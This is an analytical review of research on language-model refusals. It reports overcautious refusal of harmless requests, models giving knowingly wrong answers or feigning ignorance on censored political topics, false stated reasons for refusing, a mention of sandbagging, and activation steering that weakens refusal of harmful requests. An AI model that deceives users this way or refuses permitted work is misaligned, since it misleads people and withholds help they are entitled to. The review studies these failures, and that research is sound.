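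Calibration can also cover the decision to decline. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that came with a passage containing the answer and introduced a flaw, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or a false premise. Only mild flaws left the question answerable. Models had to either answer or decline by giving a code for the type of flaw, and state their confidence.

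All the models were badly calibrated. Their expected calibration error was between 0.226 and 0.519 on refusals and between 0.406 and 0.580 on answers. More than 73 percent of the replies came with maximum confidence, although only 40 to 69 percent were right. Models were somewhat better calibrated when they declined, and the real difference may be larger, because a justified refusal was marked wrong if it didn't name the right flaw.

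Every justified refusal in that test is an epistemic abstention. The nearest counterpart for policy refusal is *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), in which models predicted whether they would refuse a request and stated their confidence. The calibration error was 0.017 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.095 for GPT-5.2. The two studies' calibration errors aren't directly comparable, because predicting one's own behaviour is a different task from finding a flaw in a passage. Both studies also tested finished models, so they don't show how any stage of training affected calibration.

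Muhamed and colleagues compared OLMo-2 models before and after preference training with DPO, measuring accuracy but not calibration. Correct refusals became more common at every model size, with the largest gain, 3.4-fold, at 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on answerable questions also improved at every size except 7 billion.

A second benchmark named *RefusalBench* (2026) covers a different subject, biology research prompts, and uses "calibration" to mean how well a model's refusals separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were indistinguishable, but Opus 4.7 did about 65 percent worse. It refused more harmless prompts but no more of the "dual-use" ones, which have both legitimate and dangerous applications. This side effect involves only refusals on policy grounds.

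### Questions that abstention training suppresses

Training a model to admit ignorance can also make it decline questions it could have answered. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 short factual questions from Wikipedia pages and counted how often models declined them for lack of knowledge, access or certainty. Llama-3.1-405B declined 56.77 percent. The table gives results for four of the 13 models, as percentages of all questions. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published rates.

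| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 31.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0 | 30.1 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 52.6 | 43.3 |

Bang and colleagues call these "false refusals" because Wikipedia is almost certainly in the training text. But a model doesn't retain everything it was trained on, so much of the 57 percent may be proper abstention. Comparing the two 70-billion-parameter models gives a rough estimate of how much. The later one attempted 32 more questions per hundred, and got about 10 more right and 22 more wrong. If the two models know roughly the same facts, the earlier one was wrong to decline only about three in ten of those extra questions.

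Whether the largest Llama is too cautious also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. GPT-4o gave 21 more right answers per hundred questions than the Llama did, but also 32 more wrong ones. GPT-4o does better overall only if a wrong answer does less than about two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

*HalluLens* compares finished models, so it can't show what caused the difference. Llama 3's abstention training is a plausible cause. The study doesn't measure policy refusal.

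*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* compares models before and after abstention training. The researchers first asked Qwen-2.5-7B each question repeatedly, without documents, to learn which answers it knew. They then tested it with no documents, with ten irrelevant documents, and with one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones.

They also fine-tuned two versions to abstain. One used the "I don't know" variant of R-Tuning. They trained the other on prompts with irrelevant documents, using the correct answer as the target if the model already knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't. This should teach a model to rely on its own knowledge when the documents don't help. The table shows the percentage of known questions each version declined, followed by its Brier score (lower is better).

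| | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0; 0.245 | 36; 0.325 | 0; 0.079 |
| R-Tuning | 11; 0.191 | 68; 0.408 | 7; 0.127 |
| Training with irrelevant documents | 4; 0.226 | 27; 0.216 | 17; 0.164 |

Irrelevant documents alone made the original model decline over a third of the questions it could answer, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. Without documents, R-Tuning also raised the share of known questions that the model answered wrongly from 22 to 34 percent.

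The version trained with irrelevant documents handled them better but became too cautious, declining 17 percent of the known questions even when one of the documents contained the answer.

Better abstention did not consistently come with better calibration. R-Tuning improved the Brier score in the setting without documents and worsened it in the other two. The best scores in all three settings came from versions trained only on correct answers, which never declined anything. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that answers "I don't know" more often is better calibrated.

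The researchers got better results by making part of the decision outside the model. Their method measures the model's uncertainty without the documents and how much adding them changes it. It uses these two numbers to choose between answering from memory and answering from the documents, and applies a cut-off for declining only when neither source seems adequate. With ten irrelevant documents, the second version declined 27 percent of known questions on its own, 18 percent with this method, and 46 percent with a simple confidence cut-off.

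Both versions trained on the same questions, so the difference between them comes from the documents and target replies rather than from fine-tuning itself. This shows that the design of abstention training matters. But the study measures only epistemic abstention, so it can't show whether abstention training affects policy refusal.

### The order of training

Son and colleagues come closest to testing interference directly, because they trained the same models on each kind of declining and measured both. They used CRaFT for knowledge, and for safety they used *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset meant to reduce over-refusal while keeping models safe. They tried each alone, one after the other in both orders, and both mixed together.

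The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B in percent. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and AdvBench is a set of harmful requests.

| | MMLU: right | GSM8K: right | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: declined | Harmless XSTest prompts: refused | AdvBench: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63 | 66 | 27 | 31 | 26 | 21 |
| Knowledge only | 66 | 42 | 18 | 63 | 60 | 31 |
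| Safety only | 57 | 50 | 15 | 58 | 12 | 65 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 62 | 67 | 24 | 41 | 15 | 69 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 47 | 35 | 9 | 82 | 75 | 95 |
| Both mixed | 55 | 52 | 10 | 71 | 16 | 71 |

Training on knowledge first and safety second preserved Llama's general ability. Training on safety first cut its MMLU score from 63 to 47 percent and its GSM8K score from 66 to 35 percent, and the model declined most factual questions and most harmless XSTest prompts. The same pattern was weaker in the other two models. With safety first, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61 percent on MMLU and Gemma-2-9B scored 60 percent, while both scored 70 percent with knowledge first.

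Son and colleagues suggest that safety training broadly suppresses answers if it comes before the model has learned to abstain selectively. A simpler explanation is that the last stage has the most influence. *FalseReject* is designed to stop models refusing harmless requests, so training on it last would undo refusals that the knowledge stage had caused. This fits the XSTest column, where safety training alone gives 12 percent and knowledge training alone gives 60.

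But the last training stage can't explain everything. Llama scored 47 percent on MMLU after safety training followed by knowledge training, against 66 percent after knowledge training alone, so the safety training must have had a lasting effect. It may have done so through CRaFT's labels, which depend on what the model can answer. If the labels came from the safety-trained model, which got fewer questions right, more of them would have been "I don't know".

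Single comparisons of training order also need caution. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) describes two DPO runs on a Llama model, one labelled as presenting harmless examples first and the other harmful ones first. The resulting models refused 29.5 and 74.8 percent of harmless prompts, respectively. The researchers treat this gap as a sign that the training setup is fragile. It is not good evidence of an order effect, because they did not control the order in which the model actually processed the examples, and they ran each version only once. Son and colleagues' result is more convincing because it appears in three models.

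The runs with only one kind of training are more useful for judging interference. After safety training alone, all three models declined more of the factual questions in Natural Questions: Llama went from 31 to 58 percent, Qwen from 35 to 55 percent and Gemma from 40 to 53 percent. In Llama and Gemma, general damage could be the cause, since their MMLU scores fell by 6 and 15 points. (*FalseReject* reports only minimal losses of general ability from training on the same data, so the damage may come more from the training settings than from the examples.)

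Qwen is harder to explain that way. Its MMLU score fell by less than 2 points and its GSM8K score rose from 63 to 71 percent, yet the share of factual questions it declined rose by 20 points. Its right answers went from 13 to 15 percent, while its wrong answers fell from 52 to 30 percent. Safety training seems to have made this model more cautious about facts. This is the best evidence here that training in one kind of declining changes the other, but it isn't proof, because there was no comparison copy trained on unrelated material.

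Evidence for the reverse effect is more ambiguous. Knowledge training alone raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 26 to 60 percent in Llama and from 35 to 55 percent in Qwen, but lowered them from 83 to 69 percent in Gemma. CRaFT teaches models to reply "I don't know", and the tests score this reply as a refusal whatever the prompt. The published figures don't separate over-abstention, such as a model saying it doesn't know how to kill a stuck computer process, from misapplied safety rules.

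### Truthfulness steering and harmful requests

Developers can also try to reduce fabrication without teaching a model to abstain, by altering its activations to make its answers more accurate. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports that this weakens policy refusal. Two existing methods for making answers more truthful increased the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B fulfilled.

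They then looked for a single direction responsible. They took wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and used them to fine-tune a small add-on that could change the model's activations only along one line. Adding this "hallucination direction" should make the model less truthful, and subtracting it should make the model more truthful. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in AdvBench and StrongReject, another test set, that received an unsafe reply, and the percentage of TruthfulQA questions answered correctly.

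| Steering coefficient | AdvBench: unsafe | StrongReject: unsafe | TruthfulQA: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| 0 (no steering) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| −2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 15.6 |
| −3 | 27.9 | 40.9 | 20.2 |
| −4 | 68.7 | 61.3 | 23.0 |
| −5 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 26.1 |

The trade-off is clear only at strong settings. At a steering setting of −1, the model was slightly less truthful than without steering, and at −2 it gained about one point of accuracy for a small loss of safety. At −3, accuracy was nearly 6 points above the starting level, but unsafe replies to AdvBench rose from 0.8 to 27.9 percent.

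A sudden jump like this could mean that truthfulness and refusal are linked, or that a strong enough push in any direction breaks refusal. Steering by the same amount in random directions would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study reports no such test. The rising TruthfulQA scores are evidence against general damage to the model. But some of the harmful replies printed in the paper begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited", which looks like a mix of "I can't" and "I'm". Kazei's experiments showed that opening words can decide whether a model declines, so the steering may have worked partly by disrupting the start of a refusal.

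With one of the truthfulness methods, the larger models, three versions of Llama 2, gave unsafe replies to between 9 and 26 percent of AdvBench requests. The paper doesn't give their rates without the method, so it is unclear whether the rates rose.

The baselines are hard to reconcile with other work, too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the unsteered Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 0.8 percent of AdvBench, while Son and colleagues report that the same model refused only 21 percent of it. Both can be true if most of the replies were safe without being refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found such replies after ordinary instruction training, and in the smallest model tested, harmful replies became rarer while compliance rose. Still, it would be surprising if nearly four fifths of the AdvBench replies were of this kind, so Mahmoud's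 and Son's studies probably also differed in their prompts or automatic judges.

### Overlapping attention heads

Mahmoud and colleagues explain the trade-off by attention heads that contribute to both fabrication and refusal. To find them, they switched off one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed:

influence = (drop in log probability of the wrong answer) − (drop in log probability of the right answer).

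If switching off a head lowers the log probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, the head's influence is 0.4, meaning it normally favours the wrong answer. The researchers repeated this measurement with refusals and harmful replies in place of right and wrong answers, and found what they call a notable overlap between the two sets of heads. Altering the top 20 overlapping heads made the unsteered model fulfil more harmful requests.

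The comparison has two problems. First, both tests asked the model to choose between options A and B and reply with one letter, so heads that just help it choose a letter could appear in both sets. Second, the refusal test used 157 harmful requests that the steered model had already fulfilled, so steering was almost certain to weaken the refusal heads somewhat on those requests. The test on the unsteered model is more persuasive, but it also boosted heads that work against refusal, and the paper gives no comparison with 20 random heads.

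Even if the heads overlap, the study isn't about epistemic abstention, because the model became more truthful by giving more right answers and the researchers didn't measure how often it admitted ignorance. If one component controlled both kinds of declining, a model that fabricated less because it abstained more should also refuse more harmful requests, but in this study refusals fell. Itai and colleagues' example, in which subtracting the safety direction led a model to invent an actress, is closer to a test of interference, though it also relied on strong steering.

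### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

The proposed repair applies to fine-tuning, which can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless. Mahmoud and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads, and use harmful requests and wrong answers to find the features most involved in refusal and in fabrication.
2. Discard the features that appear in both groups, and treat the remaining refusal features as a set of directions to protect.
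3. At every training step, remove the part of the update that lies along those directions.

If g is the planned update and Π(g) is its component in the protected directions, the model receives g − Π(g). This applies ablation to the training update instead of the activations.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on common-sense questions. With a standard lightweight method, unsafe replies to AdvBench rose from 0.8 to 2.9 percent, and with the repair they were 0.6 percent. Accuracy on the common-sense task was about the same, at 81 and 83 percent. (The paper claims a 19-point gain in average accuracy over another kind of fine-tuning, but that average doesn't match the scores listed beside it, which imply a gain of about 6 points.)

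The difference was much larger when the training data included harmful instructions with harmful replies. The rate of unsafe replies was 55 percent with standard fine-tuning and 4 percent with the repair. Protecting 100 random features per layer instead left the rate at 40 percent, so the choice of features matters.

This is good evidence that developers can protect policy refusal while training a model on something else. It doesn't confirm the trade-off with truthfulness, because the training data were common-sense questions and the researchers didn't combine the repair with truthfulness steering. Standard fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals and also made it slightly less truthful, lowering its score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 34.8 to 33.2. Because truthfulness fell, the loss of safety, at least here, looks like a general effect of fine-tuning rather than a result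 of gains in truthfulness.

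## When the stated reason is not the real one

An assistant that has an answer but won't give it can decline honestly or dishonestly. Here, a reply counts as deceptive if it leads the user to believe something that the model's own information contradicts. (Whether a model can intend to deceive is a separate question, and most of the evidence doesn't settle it.) Suppose a model knows how to pick a front-door lock but its rules forbid it to explain. It might reply in any of four ways:

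| Kind of reply | Example | What the user may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Vague refusal | "Let's talk about something else." | Nothing in particular |
| "I can't" for "I won't" | "I can't explain how to pick that lock." | Possibly that the model lacks the ability |
| Feigned ignorance | "I don't know how people pick locks." | That the model lacks the knowledge |
| Wrong or weakened answer | Instructions that omit a crucial step | That the model has given its best answer |

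### Vague refusals and "I can't"

A vague refusal is unhelpful, but it asserts nothing false. Honesty doesn't oblige anyone to share everything they know. A doctor can honestly decline to discuss another patient but would be lying if they claimed never to have met that patient.

"I can't" is harder to judge because it can mean either inability or lack of permission. When a bank clerk says "I can't tell you her balance", everyone understands that a rule forbids it. The same words are less clear from an AI assistant, which often does lack the knowledge or the tools. The phrase is honest if the rest of the reply makes the rule plain, but misleading if the user will probably take it for a technical limit.

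False claims of inability seem to be rare when a request is openly harmful. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to sort the refusals by stated reason. The reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong in about 70 percent of refusals, the model's own rules in 6 percent, and a lack of ability in 1 percent. The other 23 percent gave no reason. Some of the claims of inability may be true, since that category includes missing tools and access. Three older models gave no reason in most of their refusals, including GPT-4o, which gave none in 92 percent. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels on 72 of 77 test refusals.

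Refusals in the largest group can also misstate the reason. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse certain requests mainly to avoid lawsuits, but the model might tell users that the requests are unethical. Li and colleagues recorded only the stated reasons, so their figures don't show how often this happens.

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes the closest thing to a documented product case, a single 86-turn conversation with a commercial assistant. The assistant readily analysed and criticised outside companies, including fictional ones. When the user asked for the same analysis of the assistant's own provider, it replied that "this functionality is not available" or that it would need internal documents. It had no internal documents for the other companies either, so the second explanation is hard to believe.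 But Lee inferred the role of policy from the pattern of replies and makes no claim about what caused the pattern, and one conversation can't show how common it is.

### Feigned ignorance on political topics

An assistant deceives the user if it says "I don't know" when it does know, but not if it says "I won't say." The false answer also does practical harm, because a user who believes it may conclude that the information doesn't exist or that nobody has recorded it.

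*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) lists "feigned ignorance/amnesia" among twelve kinds of evasive reply, along with extreme vagueness, moral lecturing, replacing the answer with official praise, and others. The paper defines it as pretending not to know well-established facts to avoid a topic. One of the paper's examples fits this definition poorly. Asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, a model described New Year lanterns and dumpling stalls and left out the protests and the killings. The reply contains no claim of ignorance, so it is closer to a weakened answer. The researchers used the list to help another model judge whether a reply was a refusal, so the list provides no separate count of feigned ignorance.

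Researchers can't establish from a reply alone that ignorance is feigned; they also need evidence that the model has the answer. Much of the relevant research concerns Chinese models, because Chinese rules introduced in 2023 require companies to restrict political content.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations per model. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, while the others refused less than 3 percent of the time. Pan and Xu count replies that claim an inability to answer as refusals, such as ChatGLM's apology that, as an AI assistant, it could "only provide objective information". They detected refusals by keywords and length, so the rates don't separate claims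 of inability from other short refusals.

DeepSeek's answers were wrong about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist, which comes close to feigned ignorance. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

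Real ignorance could explain part of this. Censors have removed many events from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it may never have encountered them. Two comparisons by Pan and Xu suggest that ignorance is not the whole explanation. Switching a model from Chinese to English changed its refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one, and the gap between Chinese and foreign models was smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model that predated the 2023 rules, also refused far less than the other three. These findings are observational, though, and don't show that a particular model knew a particular answer.

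*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered the same questions correctly. When asked to judge whether its own answers were true, the censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored one. A model that can recognise its answer as false evidently has the information that contradicts it, so these answers meet the definition of deception. The results don't show how often Qwen3 deceives in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only the 100 of their 960 questions that it answered least accurately.

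Matched requests are another way to rule out ignorance. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the setting was China. A model that can draft a document about one country can presumably draft it about another, so a claim of inability would be false. However, the researchers measured refusals in general, not claims of inability specifically, and in Chinese the models tended to deflect requests rather than refuse outright.

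Models from other countries withhold political information too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures and found some censorship in all three groups, mostly suited to each company's home audience. In tests by the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its content decisions, American models sometimes declined political requests as though another country's speech laws applied to the user (Fortune, 2026).

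Together, these studies provide strong evidence that models withhold or falsify political answers they have, but much weaker evidence about how often models do so by claiming not to know.

### Weakened and wrong answers

A weakened answer can be harder to notice than a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek's replies on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. It also found material in the model's written reasoning that was missing from its final answer, especially on topics involving the Chinese government or calls to mobilise. A user who reads only the final answer cannot tell that anything is missing.

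A model can leave something out honestly if it tells the user what is missing. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that replace or redact content while seeming to comply, and calls these strategies deceptive. That is right when the model hides the change, but in two of the paper's examples the model discloses it. In one, the model declines to repeat a Wikipedia passage because the text might be defamatory, and offers a neutral overview instead. In the other, it offers to repeat a text "with the graphic parts redacted". Both replies may be too cautious, but they don't deceive the user.

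A wrong answer is the clearest case of deception if the model has the right one. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (November 2025), which reports preliminary results. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent.

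They looked inside the model to find out why:

1. **The model still represented the right answer.** Features that mark a correct answer were more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases.
2. **The answer didn't change at the last moment.** Certain attention heads normally pick out the correct option and carry it forward. After the harmful statement, they attended about equally to both options, and often slightly more to the wrong one.
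3. **A refusal feature interfered with those heads.** This feature is normally active when the model turns down a harmful request and offers an alternative. Together with features that detect harm, it reduced the heads' attention to the right option. Suppressing this one feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent.
4. **The heads seemed to avoid whichever option looked more harmful.** When the researchers made the wrong option look more harmful to the model, accuracy rose to 81 percent.

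A score of 48 percent is about what a coin toss would give. Consistent, deliberate deception could have brought the score close to zero, since the model had the information to avoid the right option every time. The mechanism also has no step that resembles planning. It looks more like an ordinary refusal in a format that requires a letter and leaves little room to decline. Ferrando and colleagues' signal for unfamiliar names seems to divert attention in a similar way.

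The reply is still deceptive under the definition used here, because the model gives an answer that its own information contradicts. It can also be more dangerous than a refusal. Someone who jokes about poisoning a colleague and then asks which of two cleaning products is toxic could get the wrong answer, with no sign that it was wrong.

The pretrained version of the model answered every question correctly even after the harmful statement, so post-training must have either created this behaviour or brought it out. Goel and colleagues don't know which. Nobody told their model to answer wrongly, unlike in many experiments on sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which the system prompt told the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions.

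### Whether a model can report its own reason

Feigned ignorance misrepresents what a model knows. A model can also be wrong about why it declined, without having any better information to hide.

One reason to expect such errors is that the explanation can come after the decision. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out that a chat model that doesn't reason in writing has to decide whether to refuse before its first word. In the four reasoning models they tested, the written reasoning did affect the outcome. When they held the reasoning fixed, the model's choice to refuse or comply varied much less. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to the cause of a refusal than an explanation given afterward, though it may still be incomplete.

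An explanation that comes later can still be accurate, so it is most useful to test explanations when researchers know the cause of the refusal, as in some steering experiments. Arditi and colleagues made Gemma 7B warn that yoga was dangerous by adding a refusal direction, and Joad and colleagues changed the reason a model gave while it continued to refuse. These were strong artificial interventions, but they show that a model can give a plausible reason unrelated to why it refused.

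Ordinary training can do the same. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, in which the response began with a stock refusal and then gave a reason. When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the model declined on the grounds that it couldn't help with anything potentially harmful. When the researchers removed the stock refusals from the training data and kept the reasons, the resulting model explained how to inflate a balloon. It answered 71 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 39 percent for the first version, and both complied with 2 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench. On a second set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 2 to 6 percent. Balloons aren't dangerous, so the danger the model cited can't have been the real cause of its refusal. A more likely cause is a learned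 link between "blow up" and a stock refusal.

Even a real safety concern may not fully explain a refusal. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports an experiment that translated a medical model's internal state into words while it handled 20 unsafe clinical requests. Signs of safety concern appeared both in the 14 requests it refused and in the 6 it fulfilled. Signs of an intention to refuse appeared in only 5 of the 14 refused cases while the model was reading the request, but in all 14 once it began to reply. If the model had cited safety to explain its refusals, the explanation would have been true but incomplete, because the same concern didn't stop it from fulfilling the other six requests.

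People also give false reasons for their actions without lying. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) draws a comparison with confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries sincerely give false explanations for what they did. It also cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that healthy people invent reasons for their choices. A model that has no access to the cause of its refusal isn't lying either when it gives the wrong reason, but this matters little to the user, who still gets a false explanation.

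*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's description of its own rules matches its behaviour. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe how it handles various kinds of request, such as those that encourage discrimination. A second model, Gemini, used each description to write one request that Llama should refuse and one that it should fulfil, according to that description. Llama refused only 36 percent of the requests that its descriptions implied it would refuse.

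They also asked Gemini to predict Llama's response to 400 borderline requests, with and without the descriptions, and scored the benefit as

gain = (accuracy with description − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

A gain of 1 would mean that the descriptions made every prediction correct, and 0 that they didn't help. The gain was −0.09, so if Gemini had been right 70 percent of the time without the descriptions, it would have been right about 67 percent of the time with them. After the researchers trained Llama to give descriptions that matched its behaviour, the gain rose to 0.81, and Llama refused 92 percent of the requests that the new descriptions implied it would refuse. Training can therefore improve self-description, at least for this model.

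Other results are more favourable. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, four models predicted their own refusals of specific requests with 80 to 96 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 56 and 79 percent on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled. Predicting the response to a specific request is probably easier than stating a general rule, and these models were much larger than Llama-3.1-8B, so the two findings are compatible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used the same measure of gain as Pres and colleagues and found that models' explanations help to predict their behaviour. The gain was 0.11 even for Qwen 3 0.6B, a tiny model. However, the paper's main tests used tables of data, not refusals.

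All three studies test whether a model can predict what it will do, or help someone else predict it. To test stated reasons directly, researchers would ask a model whether it had declined from ignorance or because of a rule, then check the answer against what it knew and which signals affected the reply. None of the three studies did this. Until someone does, a stated reason is some evidence of why the model declined, and better evidence if the model wrote out its reasoning first.

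### Admitting knowledge and citing the rule

Under one informal proposal, a small program would scan each request for words such as "sarin" or "overdose". If it found one, it would replace the reply with a stock sentence in which the assistant claims to be technically able to explain the subject but says that safety policies forbid it.

Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. The proposal's main argument is that if this text contains false claims of ignorance, new models will learn them as facts, and each generation will fabricate more and become less well calibrated.

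The proposal offers no experiment to support this. It cites a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can encourage fabrication, but that involves teaching a model to assert facts it hasn't learned, which is nearly the opposite of teaching it to deny knowledge it has. It also cites work on overconfidence and an online discussion about training on model-written text, neither of which tests refusals. Its central example of a harmful evasion, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", isn't a claim of ignorance.

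A more modest version of the claim is plausible. Enough feigned ignorance in the training data could teach a model to abstain too often. But the model would probably retain the answers, as happened in the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested.

The stock sentence that replaces a false claim of ignorance can itself be false, because the program never checks whether the model can do what the sentence claims. A user who asks a small model how to make sarin would read that it could explain the process, even if it couldn't. The word list would also block a historian's question about a sarin attack, and a person in crisis who mentions an overdose would read that the assistant could help with self-harm but the rules forbid it.

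Another objection is that admitting knowledge can itself reveal something. If an assistant says it knows a private person's phone number but can't share it, a stalker learns that the model has the number and may try to extract it. The assistant can avoid this by saying only "I don't give out private individuals' phone numbers," which is true whether or not it has the number. It has to give this reply in both cases, because if it admitted ignorance whenever it lacked a number, citing the rule would reveal that it had one. Users may then not learn that the model also lacks the answer, but this matters little when the rule would block the answer anyway.

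Citing a rule may also invite argument. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives could affect whether people drop a request, distrust the model or rephrase, although they didn't test this. A user told that privacy is the obstacle might claim to be the person's sister. But feigning ignorance also invites persistence, because someone who believes the model lacks information may supply more details or rephrase the question. An assistant can also name a rule without debating it or describing exactly where the limit lies. If it says "I don't help with getting into other people's accounts," an honest user knows to look elsewhere, and a dishonest one learns little beyond the fact that it refused.

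## How users respond to refusals and their explanations

People seem to dislike an honest refusal more than a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 adults in the United States each rated an AI system's replies to 18 questions. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with fabrications, and least with refusals, although they rated the fabrications less accurate than the correct answers.

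### A wrong answer or no answer

The researchers chose 36 questions from TruthfulQA, such as what happens if you swallow gum. For each question, they prepared a correct answer and a plausible fabrication, and they sometimes showed a refusal instead, so differences in topic don't explain the ratings. Each of the five groups of participants saw zero, two or four refusals, and the other replies were split evenly between correct answers and fabrications. Some refusals stated only that the system was unable to answer. Others added that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

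The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Correct answers | Fabrications | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Refusals without a reason scored close to the bottom of the scale, about 1.8 points below fabrications. On a separate five-point scale for accuracy, participants rated correct answers about 3.9 and fabrications about 3.1, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so many were probably unsure about the fabrications. Participants didn't learn that some answers were fabricated until they had finished rating, so the study doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be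 false.

The choice of questions may also have made refusals look worse. A system that can't answer a question like whether brown sugar is healthier than white seems incompetent rather than careful. A refusal to give an obscure person's birthday might have scored higher. Participants also didn't lose anything by accepting a wrong answer, as a patient or a client might.

The same people were much more favourable when asked about refusals in general. They gave an average of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information. People evidently approve in principle of an assistant declining to answer when it doesn't know, but still find this unsatisfying when they want an answer.

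### When a reason helps

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points when there were two refusals (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.90). When there were four, the gain was only 0.18 points, which could be due to chance (−0.04 to 0.39). Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for frequent ones.

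Repetition may be part of the cause. Participants who saw two refusals got each of the two stock reasons once, while those who saw four got each twice. If a reason loses its effect when it starts to look like a template, more specific wording might help even when refusals are frequent. The experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of more refusals, because the two rose together.

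Refusals still went with lower satisfaction even when they were explained. Across all 18 replies, average satisfaction was 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals and 3.38 in the group with none. The difference was small, at −0.25 standard deviations (Hedges' g), and barely reached statistical significance. The two refusals had replaced one correct answer and one fabrication. If they had replaced two fabrications, as good abstention would, the average would have been about 3.26 based on the table, still below that of the system that never refused.

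### Whether refusing earns trust

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that admitting ignorance makes a system's other answers more credible, though people may trust a human adviser more for occasionally saying "I don't know". Participants rated correct answers about as accurate whether or not the system sometimes refused, and the same was true of fabrications. They also didn't think a system that sometimes refused was more confident in the answers it gave.

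However, the participants were right not to trust the refusing systems' answers more. Half of the answers were fabricated in every group, so these systems refused more often without being more reliable. The result shows that refusals alone don't make other answers more believable, but not whether people would notice, over weeks of use, that an assistant that abstains well makes fewer mistakes.

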